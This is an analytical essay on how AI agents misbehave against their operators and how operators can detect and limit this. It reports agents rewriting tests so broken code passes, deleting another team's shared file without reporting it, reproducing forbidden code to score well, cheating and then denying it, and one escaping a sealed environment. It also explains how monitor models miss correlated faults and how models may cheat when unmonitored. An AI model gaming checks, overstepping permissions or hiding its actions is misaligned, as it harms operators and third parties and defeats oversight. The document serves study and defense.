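Some of these conditions are within reach. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and they are optimistic about new methods for screening shorter sequences. They also warn that AI agents may already make many current screening procedures inadequate without upgrades. Their plan requires securing benchtop synthesizers, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on that full-time.

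## When the fault is the model's own behavior

Some faults work against the operator, the person or organization running the model. A hospital might ask a model to repair its scheduling software, and the model might change the tests so that the broken program passes. These faults matter more now that companies use models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using tools like a web browser or a command line. The operator is not an attacker and may welcome a safeguard, so the defenses depend on whether the operator notices the fault and has a reason to fix it.

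### Who has a reason to fix it

Operators notice many of their agents' faults. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted by type and severity. About 17% involved destructive actions. Users lost nothing or could recover what they lost in 79% of cases, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people mostly report what went wrong for themselves, so the collection is weak evidence about harm to others. It also misses faults that agents hide. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which combined overreach with deception.

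An operator who does notice a fault may still leave it alone. Suppose an agent causes $10,000 of damage a month and a safer setup would cost $3,000. The safer setup is worth buying if all the damage falls on the operator, but if nine-tenths of it falls on other people, the operator would be spending $3,000 to save $1,000.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a small case of this kind from a test by the AI security company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report doing so. Whoever assigned the task would have gotten the free space and had no reason to complain. A manager can resolve this kind of problem within one company, but resolving it between companies may require legal liability.

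### The rule GLM-5.3 broke

In October 2026, the security company Irregular published the most detailed outside evidence of disobedience in a leading open model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Irregular first tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that required many dependent steps. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The previous version had completed none, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (Irregular, 2026).

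Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code, which made the planted change easier to spot. No rule forbade this, but in separate tests Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from outputting code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach the right answer.

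Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A more innocent explanation for some of the violations is that a language model may not reliably detect when it is reciting. The result is equally bad either way for an operator who relies on written restrictions. Irregular advises testing how well a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and checking its reasoning and actions as well as its answers.

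Hosted models do this too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AISI tested them on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online on December 1, 2026, offers a broader comparison of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

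| Model | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

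The small differences may be chance, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the large ones are not. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors") noted that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot did badly. The two worst models, however, were closed. The power to correct a fault does little good until the developer uses it. Google can retrain Gemini 3.8 Flash or withdraw it from every customer, but the model still cheated more often than any open model in the test.

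Publishing the weights doesn't make a model cheat either. The gap in cheating between the best closed models and the open ones presumably reflects how the companies trained them. A developer can also reduce cheating from one version to the next. Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5.

A newer version isn't always better, though. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result describes what the model attempts, not what customers would experience. An operator with a downloaded model can at least decline such an upgrade indefinitely.

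### Switching, instructing and retraining

The simplest remedy is to use another model, and public comparisons such as Gray Swan's make the choice easier. But a model's ranking depends on which fault is measured. Google's Gemini 4 models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) ("AI cheating-rate tests released") reported success rates over 15 attacks of 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An operator who switched models to reduce cheating could end up with one that attackers can hijack this way.

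Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and four cheated more under the added instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure.

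With open weights, an operator can also retrain the model. Perplexity and Microsoft did this to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1. They could check their work by asking about the censored topics, but cheating is harder to check for. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek V4-Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. A retrained model might therefore pass the operator's tests but still cheat when it believes it is not being monitored.

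Retraining can also introduce the fault. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on programming tasks whose scoring the models could exploit. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated in new settings with a different structure. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. A company that trains an open model on its own tasks with a poorly designed automatic grader could accidentally teach it to cheat too.

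### Watching an agent with a second model

An operator who can't remove a fault may still catch it by having a second model check the first one's work. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that checking every step this way costs more than running the agent. Cheaper monitors make more mistakes. One monitor tested in the paper caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of sound runs. If 100 runs in 10,000 were faulty, it would catch 54 of them and raise 1,683 false alarms, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) concludes that such monitors should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review.

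Operators of open models have an advantage here, because they can record the model's internal activity. Naagarajan and Streif found that monitors using this activity did better on their agent benchmark than monitors using the length or wording of the agent's transcript.

Detecting a fault also does not guarantee that it will be stopped. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that could have been used to stop the failure. The agents detected a problem in a third of the runs, but never responded in a way that removed it. Dubey had more success with an automatic response that restarted each flagged run from the last point where the agent had gathered facts. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again.

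DebugML's *Agentic safety testing* notes that a judge reading runs one at a time misses violations visible only across many runs, such as a misuse campaign split into harmless-looking parts.

### When both checkers miss the same fault

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of an agent's faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. In general, the share that both miss is

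0.01 + 0.09ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of missed faults. At a correlation of 0.5, the operator would do better with a single checker that misses 5%.

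*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures.

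The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not a value for ρ. Answering an exam question is also a different task from spotting a cheat. In a second experiment, which comes closer to that task, Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others. It gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The inflation was often greatest for models from its own company. An operator who uses one derivative of GLM-5.3 to watch another risks the same problem, since whatever led the agent to take a shortcut may also lead the watcher to accept it.

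Choosing a watcher from another company doesn't guarantee a separate origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers (distillation). Researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an unauthorized distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Axios reported. Nobody has confirmed this, and Z.ai, GLM's developer, did not respond. If it were true, Claude would be a less independent check on GLM than it appears. Shared mistakes may help expose such links. Bradley (2024) used them to sort models into related groups in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*.

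### How varied the models are

Advocates of openness can reply that an operator free to choose among thousands of models will find better-matched checkers than one who depends on a single provider. This argument has some merit, because models differ. Gray Swan's cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Kimi K3 brought up the grader, a reference solution and the way the test was built in about 20% of its runs, while Claude and GPT models brought up all three in at most 2%. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported that 15% to 50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, so at least half did not.

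But the number of available models exaggerates their variety. Many of the models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned or compressed copies of a few originals. Operators also tend to want the most accurate models, and Kim and colleagues found that these make the most similar mistakes.

Their hiring simulation indicates how much variety is left. Each employer used a language model to rank the same résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

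In the same simulation, exclusion was much higher when every employer used one model than when employers chose from all the companies' models, but only somewhat higher when they used different models from one company. Most of the benefit came from using more than one model, which a customer of a single hosted provider can also do. These tests covered the models on offer in 2025, not the combinations operators use in practice, and private copies leave no public record of those combinations.

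A checker that isn't a language model is likely to share fewer of an agent's blind spots. For example, a script can compare an agent's claim that all tests passed with the test program's log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* favors controls of this kind, which read evidence the agent ignored and check its beliefs against the environment.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An operator can also restrict an agent's permissions so that certain actions fail even if the model attempts them. Software between the model and its tools checks each request, such as a command to delete a file, and blocks it if it breaks a fixed rule. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* describes a test in which researchers told five leading models to cheat. One such rule cut successful cheats by about 79%. Dang works for a security company, which has an interest in the result, but the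 mechanism is plausible because the rule doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

An agent that must ask permission before every deletion saves its operator less work, and a rule about deleting files doesn't stop an agent from reciting forbidden code or misreporting its results. Barriers can also have flaws, as OpenAI found when its models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

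The operator has to choose these limits, which again raises the problem of harm that falls on somebody else. But the people who might be harmed can also set permissions. The team that lost its file from the shared cache could have stopped anyone outside the team from deleting it, without knowing which model its colleagues were using or whether they had set any limits on it.
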